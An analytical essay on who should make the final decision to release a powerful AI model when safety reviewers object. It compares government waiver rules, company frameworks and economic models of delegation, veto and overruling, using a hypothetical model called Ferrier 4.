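Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that includes OIRA. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use Ferrier 4 to decide which disability claims to refuse. The agency first works out whether this use is high-impact, which it plainly is. It must then follow seven minimum practices:

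- test the system before using it
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it in use
- train the staff who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight
- give people a way to appeal
- take account of feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system, and an official must accept the remaining risk. That official can override the reviewer's objection and accept the risk without a waiver.

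The agency's Chief AI Officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, may waive one or more of the seven practices for a particular system after assessing its risks in its setting. The officer must find in writing either that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For example, a benefits agency with a surge in emergency claims might argue that months of testing would leave people without money for food.

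The officer must keep a central record of waivers, reconsider them when conditions change significantly and report them to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary. These duties create a better record than OpenAI's framework requires when its leadership rejects advice. The weakness is that the same memorandum makes Chief AI Officers responsible for promoting the use of AI in their agencies, so the person who grants a waiver may also have to answer for a slow rollout. The officer also does not need OMB's agreement before granting a waiver.

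M-25-21 does not govern AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered a separate policy for AI in those systems within 90 days and suggested keeping it as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject.

### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. As Lawfare explains, the directive bans no weapons, though people often think it does. It only determines which ones need an extra review.

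That review happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. Any of the three can block the weapon by withholding approval, but all of them are senior leaders with wide duties. The specialists who test weapons and examine their legality supply evidence but have no vote.

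Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles, since a human could not approve each shot in time. The directive also doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI system built to break into enemy networks would not need this review. Officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review, which makes it harder to get a lower-risk design approved and then field a riskier one.

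Breaking Defense reported that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review. The Deputy Secretary is the Pentagon's second most senior official and outranks all three people whose approval would otherwise be needed. "Urgent" is a loose test that many situations could meet in wartime.

The Pentagon has published little about how often this happens. It issued the first version of the directive in 2012. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The outlet gave two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or those that did had received waivers. In 2023 the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous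 weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators may know more than the public.

The 2023 rules may not last much longer. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, but the department had apparently not published a new version by early December. The memorandum also told officials to ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system the military depends on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had earlier retaliated against Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's contract terms had given it a kind of outside veto, which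 the administration does not want suppliers to have.

### How the arrangements compare

Both waivers are closer to a bypass that the rules allow than to Ferrier's override, because a waiver can remove the review, leaving no objection to reject.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | Grounds for going against or around the review | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK institute testing | The developer | Any | The developer and officials; the public if the testers may publish |
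| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA Director on whether a model is covered; the developer on release | Any, since taking part is voluntary | The developer and the agencies involved |
| Export controls of June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | None stated, as no specialist review was required | The company, which told the public |
| M-25-21 waiver | The agency's Chief AI Officer | A written finding of greater overall risk or an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | OMB, and the public through a summary |
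| Directive 3000.09 waiver | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | Pentagon officials, and possibly Congress |

NSPM-11 sets tighter limits on a different kind of exception. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head may keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it. The agency head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate that report.

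## The case for giving leadership the final decision

Companies and governments mostly give the final decision to senior people. A serious argument for this is that deciding whether to release a model means trading off many goals, and specialist safety reviewers are responsible for only one of them, safety. Someone has to weigh all of these goals and answer for the result, so that person must be able to overrule the reviewers.

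Ferrier's evaluators know that attackers got past the filter 11 times in 200, but not how many flaws the bank would find in its own software during the six weeks, or what the hospital group would lose by moving its training to July. The bank's flaws concern safety too, since criminals can exploit any it fails to find. If the evaluators could veto the release, the one person who had read all the papers could not act on them.

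The conclusion does not strictly follow. A chief executive could weigh everything and still have to stay within a limit that the reviewers set, much as a manager chooses between projects within a fixed budget. But whoever sets the limit faces the same trade-offs. Ferrier's threshold of 20 practice networks balances the risk of cyberattacks against the benefits of useful software, whether or not the evaluators thought of it that way.

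### Accountability and energy

The best-known version of the argument comes from American government. Kagan (2001), who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, argued in *Presidential Administration* that federal agencies are more accountable and more effective when the president directs their decisions.

Part of the accountability comes from visibility. Most people know who the president is, but hardly anyone can name the official who drafted a rule. The rest comes from elections, because a president who needs support across the country has reason to consider the general public and not just one industry or region. Kagan argued that career staff, interest groups and congressional committees all have weaker ties to the public than the president does, though she did not claim that an election settles the details of regulation. She wrote that experts have "neither democratic warrant nor special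 competence" to make the value judgments behind most policy.

The argument about effectiveness starts from the fact that an agency regulating one risk has no good way to compare it with the risks other agencies regulate, so someone above them has to set priorities. Kagan also wanted what Alexander Hamilton called "energy", the ability to change course quickly. Large organisations tend to keep doing what they have always done, and she thought that Ronald Reagan and Clinton had both overcome this, Reagan to reduce regulation and Clinton to add to it. The argument assumes that a government's ability to act matters more than avoiding every mistake. That is easier to accept for a rule, which the next president can repeal, than for an AI release that leads to a disaster.

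A developer might seek the same benefits from a central group of technical experts. For government, Justice Stephen Breyer proposed a similar corps of regulatory specialists at some distance from the president. Kagan objected that such a corps would be less accountable and would probably become as rigid as the agencies below it.

She also set two limits on her argument that matter for AI developers. One concerns purely scientific findings, which she saw no good reason for a president to displace or ignore, partly because White House staff share the president's political interests and know less than agency staff. But she favoured a strong presidential role in deciding how much protection people should have when the science is uncertain. By this standard, Ferrier's chief executive may decide that the danger is worth accepting but may not declare that the filter works. The chance of a disaster,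 which the evaluators put at 2% and the chief executive at 0.5%, is harder to classify. It depends partly on the tests and partly on a guess about which model attackers will choose, and evaluators have no special knowledge of what attackers will do.

An argument based on visible responsibility also gives little support to overrides that nobody outside the company can detect. Reagan usually hid the White House's influence on agencies, while Clinton issued public orders and claimed the results as his own. Kagan preferred Clinton's method, although it asserted more power, because the public could then assign credit or blame. At OpenAI, however, leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without publishing it.

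### Gathering what other people know

A central office may also know things that no specialist does. Sunstein (2013) headed OIRA, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, for three years, and in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* he described it as an "information aggregator". An environmental agency writing a rule may not know how it will affect farmers or the power supply, so OIRA collects comments from the Departments of Agriculture and Energy, which do know, and passes them on to the agency.

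The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a society needs is scattered among many people. On this view, the generalist does not have to be wiser than the specialist, because other specialists supply the knowledge the first one lacks. At OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, career officials with technical expertise do much of the work, and a long delay usually means they are still trying to settle a technical or legal point. Sunstein reported that about 76% of the actions OIRA reviewed between January 2009 and August 2012 changed during review, although some of the changes were cosmetic.

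The former administrator acknowledged that his account was impressionistic. Rabinowitz (2013), in *Former Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Administrator Paints Unrecognizably Rosy Picture*, replied that agencies and public interest advocates described what happened behind closed doors very differently.

Even if Sunstein is right, his defence supports a power to consult more than a power to overrule. He says agencies can and do decline suggestions they disagree with. Ferrier could have someone gather the views of the bank, the hospital group, the lawyers and the evaluators without letting that person reject the evaluators' advice. The best reply is that people answer a coordinator's messages more promptly when the coordinator can hold up their work.

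Experience at Anthropic supports this reply, though in that case central authority helped the safety staff. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the company's effort to stop users from getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built filters, which engineers then had to fit into the systems that serve customers and keep cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that partner companies selling access to the models used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

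The departments involved knew from the company's policy that leadership wanted the work done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved such strong protection, though he was unsure whether it had been worth the effort. A team of evaluators with a veto could have blocked a release until the filters worked, but it could not have made six departments build them.

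### Why developers want room to change course

Karnofsky was mainly defending a different change, in which Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. He led that revision and is married to the company's president. He called a rigid commitment a double-edged sword because it makes the wrong decision harder to take later if the people who write it foresee the future correctly, and the right decision harder if they don't.

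Karnofsky's main example was security. The old policy implied that models at the next level of capability would need protection from hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought such models could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect them in time without a pause, possibly of years, or restrictions that would slow the company just as much. He also worried that earlier targets had led security staff to focus on a few prominent measures instead of many small improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

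Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because finding that it had would have forced the company to stop or slow down, a major setback. He did not think his colleagues had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure. An advisory system might do that, because evaluators can report bad news more freely if it does not automatically halt the company.

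He also thought a strict rule would take effect long before anyone could prove a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a period might persuade nobody else to follow. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

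These are good reasons to avoid fixed rules, but they do not show who should have the discretion. A reviewer with a veto could also consider competitors, weak evidence and the drawbacks of delay when deciding whether to use it. Karnofsky's argument favours leadership only if reviewers would use their discretion worse than leaders would.

### Whether reviewers object too often

The usual reason for expecting this is blame, which falls on reviewers for a disaster but hardly at all for a delay.

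A purely self-interested reviewer objects to a release when the chance of disaster is greater than their personal loss from a delay divided by their personal loss from clearing a disastrous release. If the blame for a disaster would be a thousand times worse for the reviewer than a delay, the reviewer objects whenever the chance is above 0.1%. On the figures for Ferrier's six-week delay, releasing had the lower expected cost until the chance reached 0.9%. The reviewer would therefore delay every release with a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 0.9%, even though delaying had the higher expected cost.

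In practice, false alarms also hurt reviewers, because executives will stop reading reports from an evaluator who objects to every launch. The danger of excessive caution is therefore greater when reviewers hold a veto than when they only advise and need to keep leadership's attention. Kagan's complaint about slow agencies only partly supports this argument, since she blamed their inertia for too little regulation as well as too much.

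Leadership also has to recognise which objections are excessive. A chief executive who cannot judge the tests may discount every warning by half, including the one that should have stopped the release. Reviewers who expect this will make their warnings stronger. Economists have studied this problem formally, and their results favour central control less than one might expect.

### A model of headquarters and its divisions

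Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modelled a company with two divisions of equal size. Each division's manager privately knows the local conditions, which call for a particular decision. The divisions also gain from making similar decisions. The profit of the first is

*K*₁ − (*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² − *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

Here *K*₁ is the most the first division could earn, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two decisions, and *θ*₁ is the decision that would best suit its conditions. The first squared term is the loss from a poor fit with those conditions. The second is the loss from poor coordination, and *δ* measures how much coordination matters.

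Each manager puts a weight *λ* on their own division's profit and 1 − *λ* on the other's. At *λ* = ½ they care about both equally, and at *λ* = 1 they care only about their own. Headquarters wants the highest total profit but can't see either division's conditions, so it has to rely on the managers' reports. The managers can exaggerate without penalty because nobody can check what they say, which economists call "cheap talk". The company can choose in advance who will make the decisions, but it cannot commit to how the decision-maker will use the reports.

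Suppose Ferrier has a coding tool and a chat app, and must decide how strict each one's filter should be. On its own, the coding tool would do best with a setting of 10 and the chat app with 0, and *δ* is 1. If headquarters knew this, it would compromise on 6 and 4. A coding manager with *λ* = 1 would prefer headquarters to believe that the coding tool needed 15, because headquarters would then choose 9 and 6. Headquarters expects the exaggeration and stops taking precise figures at face value. In equilibrium, a manager can convey only a rough range for the division's conditions, and the range widens as those conditions become more unusual. If warnings about a dangerous model worked the same way, leadership would get its vaguest information about the most extreme dangers.

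The alternative is to let the managers talk to each other and then set their own filters. They tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. But headquarters' advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. When *δ* rises from 1 to 9, headquarters forces the two settings closer together, and the figure the coding manager would want it to believe rises from 15 to 19. Under delegation, the figure the coding manager would want the chat manager to believe falls from 30 to about 21, because a colleague who badly needs to coordinate will adjust with less exaggeration.

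Surprisingly, if *λ* is no higher than 17/28, meaning that each manager cares about the other division at least about two-thirds as much as their own, delegation does better than headquarters however large *δ* becomes. The two do equally well at the extremes, where the managers have no bias or only coordination matters. Delegation also does better at any level of bias if coordination matters little enough. Headquarters does better only when coordination is important and the managers are strongly biased.

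Alonso and colleagues found a practical example at General Motors. In 1923, its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while the division managers kept their authority. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) points out that better communication technology does not remove the case for delegation, because managers would still have reasons to mislead.

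### What the model means for a developer

Two product teams are fairly similar to the divisions in the model. If both depend on Ferrier's reputation and share its profits, their managers may do better to agree on filters themselves than to send competing claims to the chief executive.

A product team and a safety team are less likely to meet the conditions for delegation. Managers reward the product team for launches and the safety team for finding problems, so each may care little about the other's goal. A release also requires close coordination, because Ferrier cannot both launch on 12 May and wait until 23 June. Headquarters does better when bias is strong and the need for coordination is great. This is probably the model's best support for letting leadership decide.

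Other features of a developer weaken that support. Some safety evidence can be verified, unlike the messages in the model. The chief executive can ask someone to repeat the 200 attacks and count how many succeed, although nobody can check the 2% estimate in the same way. The managers in the model send only one round of messages, while evaluators who work with the same executives for years have a reputation for accuracy to protect. A developer could also try to commit in advance to how leadership must treat an objection, which Alonso and colleagues assume is impossible.

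The success of delegation in the model also does not justify a veto, because delegation gives each manager control over their own division's decision, whereas a veto gives the safety team control over the product team's decision.

The largest gap is that headquarters in the model cares only about the total profit of the two divisions. A cyberattack on an unrelated hospital does not reduce that profit unless the company has to pay for it. The model can therefore show when central decisions are better for Ferrier, but not when they are better for everyone else.

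### Whether leadership answers for the result

The argument for leadership depends on whoever makes the final decision being accountable for the result, and a chief executive answers to fewer people than a president does. Investors and directors can punish a late launch. People whose bank accounts are emptied after a cyberattack have no vote at the company and may never learn which model the attackers used. Kagan's comparison between leaders and experts might still slightly favour executives, because reviewers do not answer to the public either. But a president's advantage over an agency's staff comes from winning a national election, which executives have not done. Kagan also relied on Congress and the courts to keep presidential power within limits.

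Some scholars still doubt that presidents are accountable enough. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) replied to Kagan that agencies, and especially their professional staff, should be able to resist the White House.

Readers raised similar doubts about Anthropic in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One argued that the old commitment to pause had always depended on leadership thinking that pausing was a good idea, since leadership could otherwise change the policy. Karnofsky had already addressed this objection in the post, writing that revising the policy took a year of hard work. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, so later revisions came faster, though they may have been small. Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive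 both stood to become extremely rich when the company went public.

Financial incentives can distort the decision even if the executives are honest and trust their reviewers. Suppose Ferrier is worth $4 billion. A disaster that costs $10 billion would bankrupt it, but its owners could lose no more than the $4 billion, and the victims would bear most of the rest. For the owners, a delay costing $90 million is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 2.25%, and the evaluators put it at 2%. The chief executive could accept every figure in their report, serve the owners faithfully and still release in May, although the expected loss to society would be $200 million.

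A board that must put the public first could correct for this, as could executives who care about people outside the company. Karnofsky thinks many people at Anthropic do care. He also thinks a strict policy would achieve little at a company whose leaders didn't, because they would abandon it as soon as it became expensive. That is a fair objection to relying on voluntary promises, and also a reason not to rely on leadership's judgment alone. He agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies.

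## The case for a specialist veto

A veto would deal with leaders' distorted incentives by taking away their power to release a model that the reviewers had refused to clear. Ferrier's executives would still decide what to build, when to propose a release and whether to go ahead once the reviewers had cleared a model.

Specialist reviewers know more about a model's dangers than executives do, and they gain less from its launch. An executive who can overrule them will be most tempted to do so when the launch is most profitable. More capable models are probably both more profitable and more dangerous, so reviewers who can only advise may be overruled in the cases where their review matters most.

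Some mistakes are also permanent. If Ferrier wrongly holds its model back in May, it can release it in June, but if it wrongly releases the model and criminals use it to steal a hospital's patient records, withdrawing the model will not get the records back. Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, similarly wrote in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he feared the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, and thought this the right attitude where nobody can recover from a failure.

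Outside testers face the same difficulty when they can only advise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

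### Who has proposed a veto

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, prompted two explicit proposals. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, complained that the company treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, with leadership making both. He wanted a risky release to need the agreement of four groups: the Preparedness team that ran the tests, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. Each would also have a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency until people had time to think. He believed such a rule would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could only advise.

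Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, made the narrower suggestion of giving the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team each "veto power" over development as well as release. Akash thought an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, in the judgment of either one, was reason enough to stop, even if the chief executive disagreed. OpenAI adopted neither proposal in its 2025 framework.

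Other proposals put the power further from management. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single national project to build very capable AI have a board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. Technical staff could also start an emergency pause. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "more serious and binding regulation of AI", comparable to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs.

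### Why reviewers investigate less when leaders can overrule them

These proposals assume that specialists already have the knowledge they need. But specialists have to work to acquire it, and how hard they work may depend on whether anyone can ignore their findings.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive with no time to study a model will usually approve whatever the evaluators recommend, so the evaluators have real authority without formal authority. But they know before they start work that a chief executive who has studied the model and prefers a different decision will overrule them.

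In the model, leadership and its subordinates look for the best of several projects, and each side can put in effort for a chance of learning what every project is worth. For Ferrier, the projects could be different release plans. Let *E* be the chance that leadership learns the answer and *b* the value to the evaluators of getting the plan they like best. If leadership gets its favourite plan instead, the evaluators receive on average only a fraction *β* of *b*. When leadership can overrule them, raising their own chance of success is worth

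(1 − *E*) × *b*,

because their findings affect the decision only if leadership has learned nothing. When leadership cannot overrule them, it is worth

(1 − *βE*) × *b*.

This is larger whenever the two sides disagree at all, because *β* is then below 1. The evaluators' findings now always count. If they fail to investigate, they lose only the difference between their favourite plan and the one leadership would have suggested.

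Suppose *E* is 50%, *β* is one half, and additional effort gets harder at a steady rate, so that the evaluators' chance of learning the answer equals the number multiplying *b*. They then learn it 50% of the time if leadership can overrule them and 75% if it can't.

In exchange, leadership loses control. If its own knowledge stays at 50%, leadership gains from handing over the decision only if the evaluators' favourite plan is worth, on average, more than 75% as much to it as its own favourite. Many executives would doubt that a safety team's plan met that standard. But Aghion and Tirole measured the loss by leadership's own goals. If part of what Ferrier's leaders lose is profit from a launch that endangers other people, the public may gain from a transfer of authority that leadership would rightly consider bad for the company.

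Evaluators may also withhold early results from a boss who can overrule them, because those results help the boss investigate and then reject their advice. In the model, subordinates withhold these results when their goals differ enough from leadership's. People whom nobody can overrule never lose by sharing them. If the goals are close, subordinates may share more than independent experts do. Aghion and Tirole added that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship.

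There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants played a game about delegating decisions. Many subordinates put in less effort than would have earned them the most money, so lacking authority discouraged them more than their financial incentives could explain. People in charge often kept their authority when giving it up would have earned them more. *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* describes a lender that gave some loan officers more authority and less oversight. These officers worked harder to gather "soft" information, which is hard for others to verify, and relied on it more. The evaluators' 2% estimate for Ferrier 4 is soft in this sense. Still, a safety evaluator who fears a disaster may work hard even as an adviser, where a loan officer would not.

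### When a veto makes reviewers lazier

A referee gave Aghion and Tirole an example in which the right to decide may instead discourage subordinates from investigating. If they have an option that they like fairly well and that needs no investigation, they may simply choose it. For a safety reviewer, that option is to say no. Aghion and Tirole replied that a sensible employer would rule out such an option in advance or keep a veto over it. That doesn't help here, because a reviewer who isn't allowed to say no has no veto.

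In *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, Stephenson (2007) asked how making an action harder to take affects an agency's effort to find out whether the action is wise. The agency investigates more if it would act without further information, and less if it would otherwise leave things alone. This is because information is most useful to an agency that would otherwise be torn between acting and not acting.

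The same reasoning works for a veto. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. Vetoing a dangerous model gains the evaluator 100 points, and vetoing a safe one loses 20. Without more information, the evaluator will veto, for an expected gain of 16 points. Learning the truth would raise this to 30 by preventing vetoes of safe models, so investigating first is worth 14 points.

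If having to defend a veto with written evidence and a hearing takes 10 points off the evaluator's payoff, a blind veto is worth only 6 points and an informed one 27, so the investigation is worth 21. If it takes off 40 points, the evaluator would no longer veto without evidence, and the value of investigating falls to 18. At 100 points, investigating is worth nothing. A veto that takes some work to use should therefore produce better-informed reviewers than one they can use with a single word.

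Random overruling, by contrast, makes every finding less useful. If defending an objection had no downside but leadership ignored half of all objections regardless of merit, the investigation would be worth 7 points rather than 14.

### Who becomes a specialist

Authority also affects who takes the job and how long they stay. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a legislature that decides how much discretion to give an official over two periods. The official chooses whether to acquire expertise and whether to stay for the second period. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about material rewards such as pay.

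In the model, expertise is hard to acquire and worth most in the job where someone acquired it. The same is true for an evaluator who spends two years learning how Ferrier's filters fail. Much of that knowledge is useless at another company, so it is wasted if Ferrier dismisses the evaluator or ignores the findings.

Gailmard and Patty found two possible outcomes. If the legislature offers enough discretion and job security, all the zealots become experts and try to stay, while the slackers do neither. Otherwise nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after the first period. Expertise disappears when officials are unlikely to keep their jobs, when their pay is too far below what they could earn elsewhere, or when their goals are so far from the legislature's that it won't trust them with discretion. OpenAI's one-year terms on its Safety Advisory Group look unwise by this standard, although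 members who lose their seats may still keep their jobs at the company.

This result supports giving specialists authority but undermines the idea that they are neutral. In the model, experts never master the subject and then carry out somebody else's wishes. Ferrier's most knowledgeable evaluators would probably worry about AI more than most of the public does, and with a veto they would block some releases that the public would accept. Supporters of a veto can reply that executives lean toward release, and that a release both groups accept is more likely to be sound than one only the executives accept.

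### Two judges and a dangerous model

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. They compared a hierarchy, where two judges must both accept a project, with a system where either judge can accept it alone. When both must agree, fewer bad projects are accepted, but so are fewer good ones.

Suppose reviewers and leadership each approve 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If reviewers have a veto, a model needs approval from both, so 4% of dangerous models (20% of 20%) and 81% of safe ones (90% of 90%) get through.

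Now let leadership overrule objections. Ferrier releases every model that its reviewers clear, and leadership takes a second look at the rest. The reviewers pass 20% of dangerous models, and leadership then passes a fifth of the remaining 80%, which makes 36% in all. For safe models the total is 99%. (If leadership ignored the reviewers and used only its own judgment, the figures would be 20% and 90%.)

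Out of 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, the veto lets through 2 dangerous models and about 770 safe ones. With overruling, 18 dangerous models and about 940 safe ones get through. For each dangerous release it prevents, the veto holds up about 11 safe models. The veto is better if a dangerous release does more than 11 times as much harm as a safe one does good. At Ferrier, the disaster would be about 111 times as harmful as the delay. At that ratio, the veto does better as long as more than about one model in 200 is dangerous.

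These results depend on the two judges being independent, but Ferrier's chief executive relies heavily on the evaluators' own report. The table shows the results if the judges share a single judgment half the time or all the time, and if leadership approves everything.

| How the judges behave | With a veto: dangerous and safe models released | With overruling: dangerous and safe models released |
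|---|---|---|
| They judge independently | 4% and 81% | 36% and 99% |
| They share one judgment half the time | 12% and 85.5% | 28% and 94.5% |
| They always share one judgment | 20% and 90% | 20% and 90% |
| Leadership approves everything | 20% and 90% | 100% and 100% |

If leadership and the reviewers always reach the same conclusion from the same report, the veto makes no difference, and an error in the report misleads both. The veto matters most when leadership approves everything. It then prevents four-fifths of the dangerous releases, although the reviewers are the only real check left.

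Requiring more signatures soon blocks many safe models too. If all four of Zvi's groups had to agree and each judged independently at the same rates, fewer than 0.2% of dangerous models would get through, but only 66% of safe ones would.

Sah and Stiglitz also found that judges adjust to the rule. When two judges must both agree, each accepts weaker evidence because each knows the other is checking. If Ferrier's judges relaxed enough to pass 30% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, the veto would let through 9% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, letting either judge accept a project worked better than requiring both to agree when most projects were bad, because each judge became stricter. Gains and losses were equal in that example, but a disastrous AI release is much worse than a delay.

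### Delay

A veto holds up 19% of safe models in the basic example, compared with 1% when leadership may overrule. Ferrier can resubmit a vetoed model, which weakens the objection executives would raise, that a veto stalls safe models. If the judges retest the model each time and their mistakes are independent, 99.3% of safe models will get through within three attempts. So will 11.5% of dangerous models, still far below the 36% that pass when leadership may overrule. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because judges will repeat some of their mistakes and each retest takes time.

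Resubmission helps only if the company knows what would satisfy the reviewers. *What Should Be Done* criticised the US government's treatment of new models in 2026 because nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what standard a developer had to meet. A safety team could be just as vague, but Ferrier's evaluators named a filter and a date.

If the company could release its model once a review deadline passed, reviewers could not block the release by stalling, but executives would benefit from keeping the safety team too small to finish on time. It would be safer for the company to send an unfinished review to the board and hold the model until the directors decide.

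### Mistaken and compliant reviewers

Specialists sometimes miss dangers, and a veto cannot stop a release that worries nobody. But leadership can still refuse to release a model that was wrongly cleared, whether the reviewers hold a veto or only advise, and even if they cleared it because they own shares in the company or want to please a manager. A veto adds only the risk that reviewers wrongly block a release, which is usually easier to put right. The case for a veto is weaker if the blocked model would have protected people, as Ferrier 4 might have protected the bank.

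Appointments pose a greater threat. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that under OpenAI's 2023 framework the chief executive already chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group for year-long terms and could override them. Executives who can overrule a stubborn reviewer have little reason to avoid appointing one, but if they lose that power, they will look harder for someone agreeable. A reader of Akash's post made this point, and would rather have an adviser who spots problems and has to persuade people than a veto holder who spots none.

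Suppose leadership approves every model it can. An adviser who recognises 80% of dangerous models and wins half the arguments will stop 40% of them. A compliant veto holder who recognises 20% will stop 20%. The company would be safer with the adviser, but if it chose the veto holder, it could advertise the veto and outsiders might trust it more than they should.

The remedy is to take the power of appointment away from the executives whom the veto restrains. The board could appoint the reviewer for a long fixed term and keep the sole power to dismiss them, which would also provide the job security in Gailmard and Patty's model. The company would also have to protect the reviewer's staff, because a reviewer without people to run the tests could make little use of a veto. One of Akash's two vetoes would have gone to the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose work the company has since divided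 among other teams.

### Whom a veto holder answers to

A reviewer with a long term and protection from dismissal may answer to nobody, which worries people who want decisions to rest with someone the public can identify and blame. A reviewer with a veto has less power than a chief executive, because they cannot use it to launch a product or commit the company to a strategy. But because they can block every release, they can still demand almost anything in return for their approval.

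A specialist veto would work better if safety judgments were public. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests that organisations with early access to a model regularly publish reports on whether they consider it safe. The reports would be advisory at first, and over time they would show which organisations judged well. A developer could choose veto holders with a similar record of good judgment and publish their reasons for each refusal. These records would be lopsided, however, because wrong refusals are much harder to detect than wrong approvals.

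Saunders thought that people making high-risk decisions should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they could get. On that view, the final decision belongs to officials outside the company who answer to elected politicians, and Amodei's call for binding regulation leads to the same conclusion. But the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 gave no standard for stopping Anthropic's model, so giving the veto to government does not guarantee that officials will explain how they used it.

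## The case for overruling only under set conditions

A chief executive with the final decision and a reviewer with a veto can both act without giving reasons. The third answer lets leadership overrule its reviewers only if it explains its reasons in writing, keeps a record of the objection and informs a more independent body.

Ferrier's chief executive may know something about rivals or attackers that the evaluators don't, and giving the evaluators a veto would waste that knowledge. But to outsiders, an executive with better information looks much like one who just wants the launch to go ahead. Setting conditions for overruling the evaluators helps to tell them apart, because an executive with a good reason loses little by writing it down and showing it to the board.

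### How much an objection should count

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and reviewers object to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they object to 40 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A model they object to therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%.

At a 30% chance of disaster, release has the lower expected harm only if the disaster would be less than about 3.4 times as bad as holding back. If the reviewers object to 40% of safe models, they raise 380 false alarms and the same 40 correct ones. The chance of danger after an objection is then about 10%, and the threshold rises to 10.5 times. Leadership has more reason to overrule reviewers who object too often, but their objection still roughly doubles the chance of danger from the original 5%.

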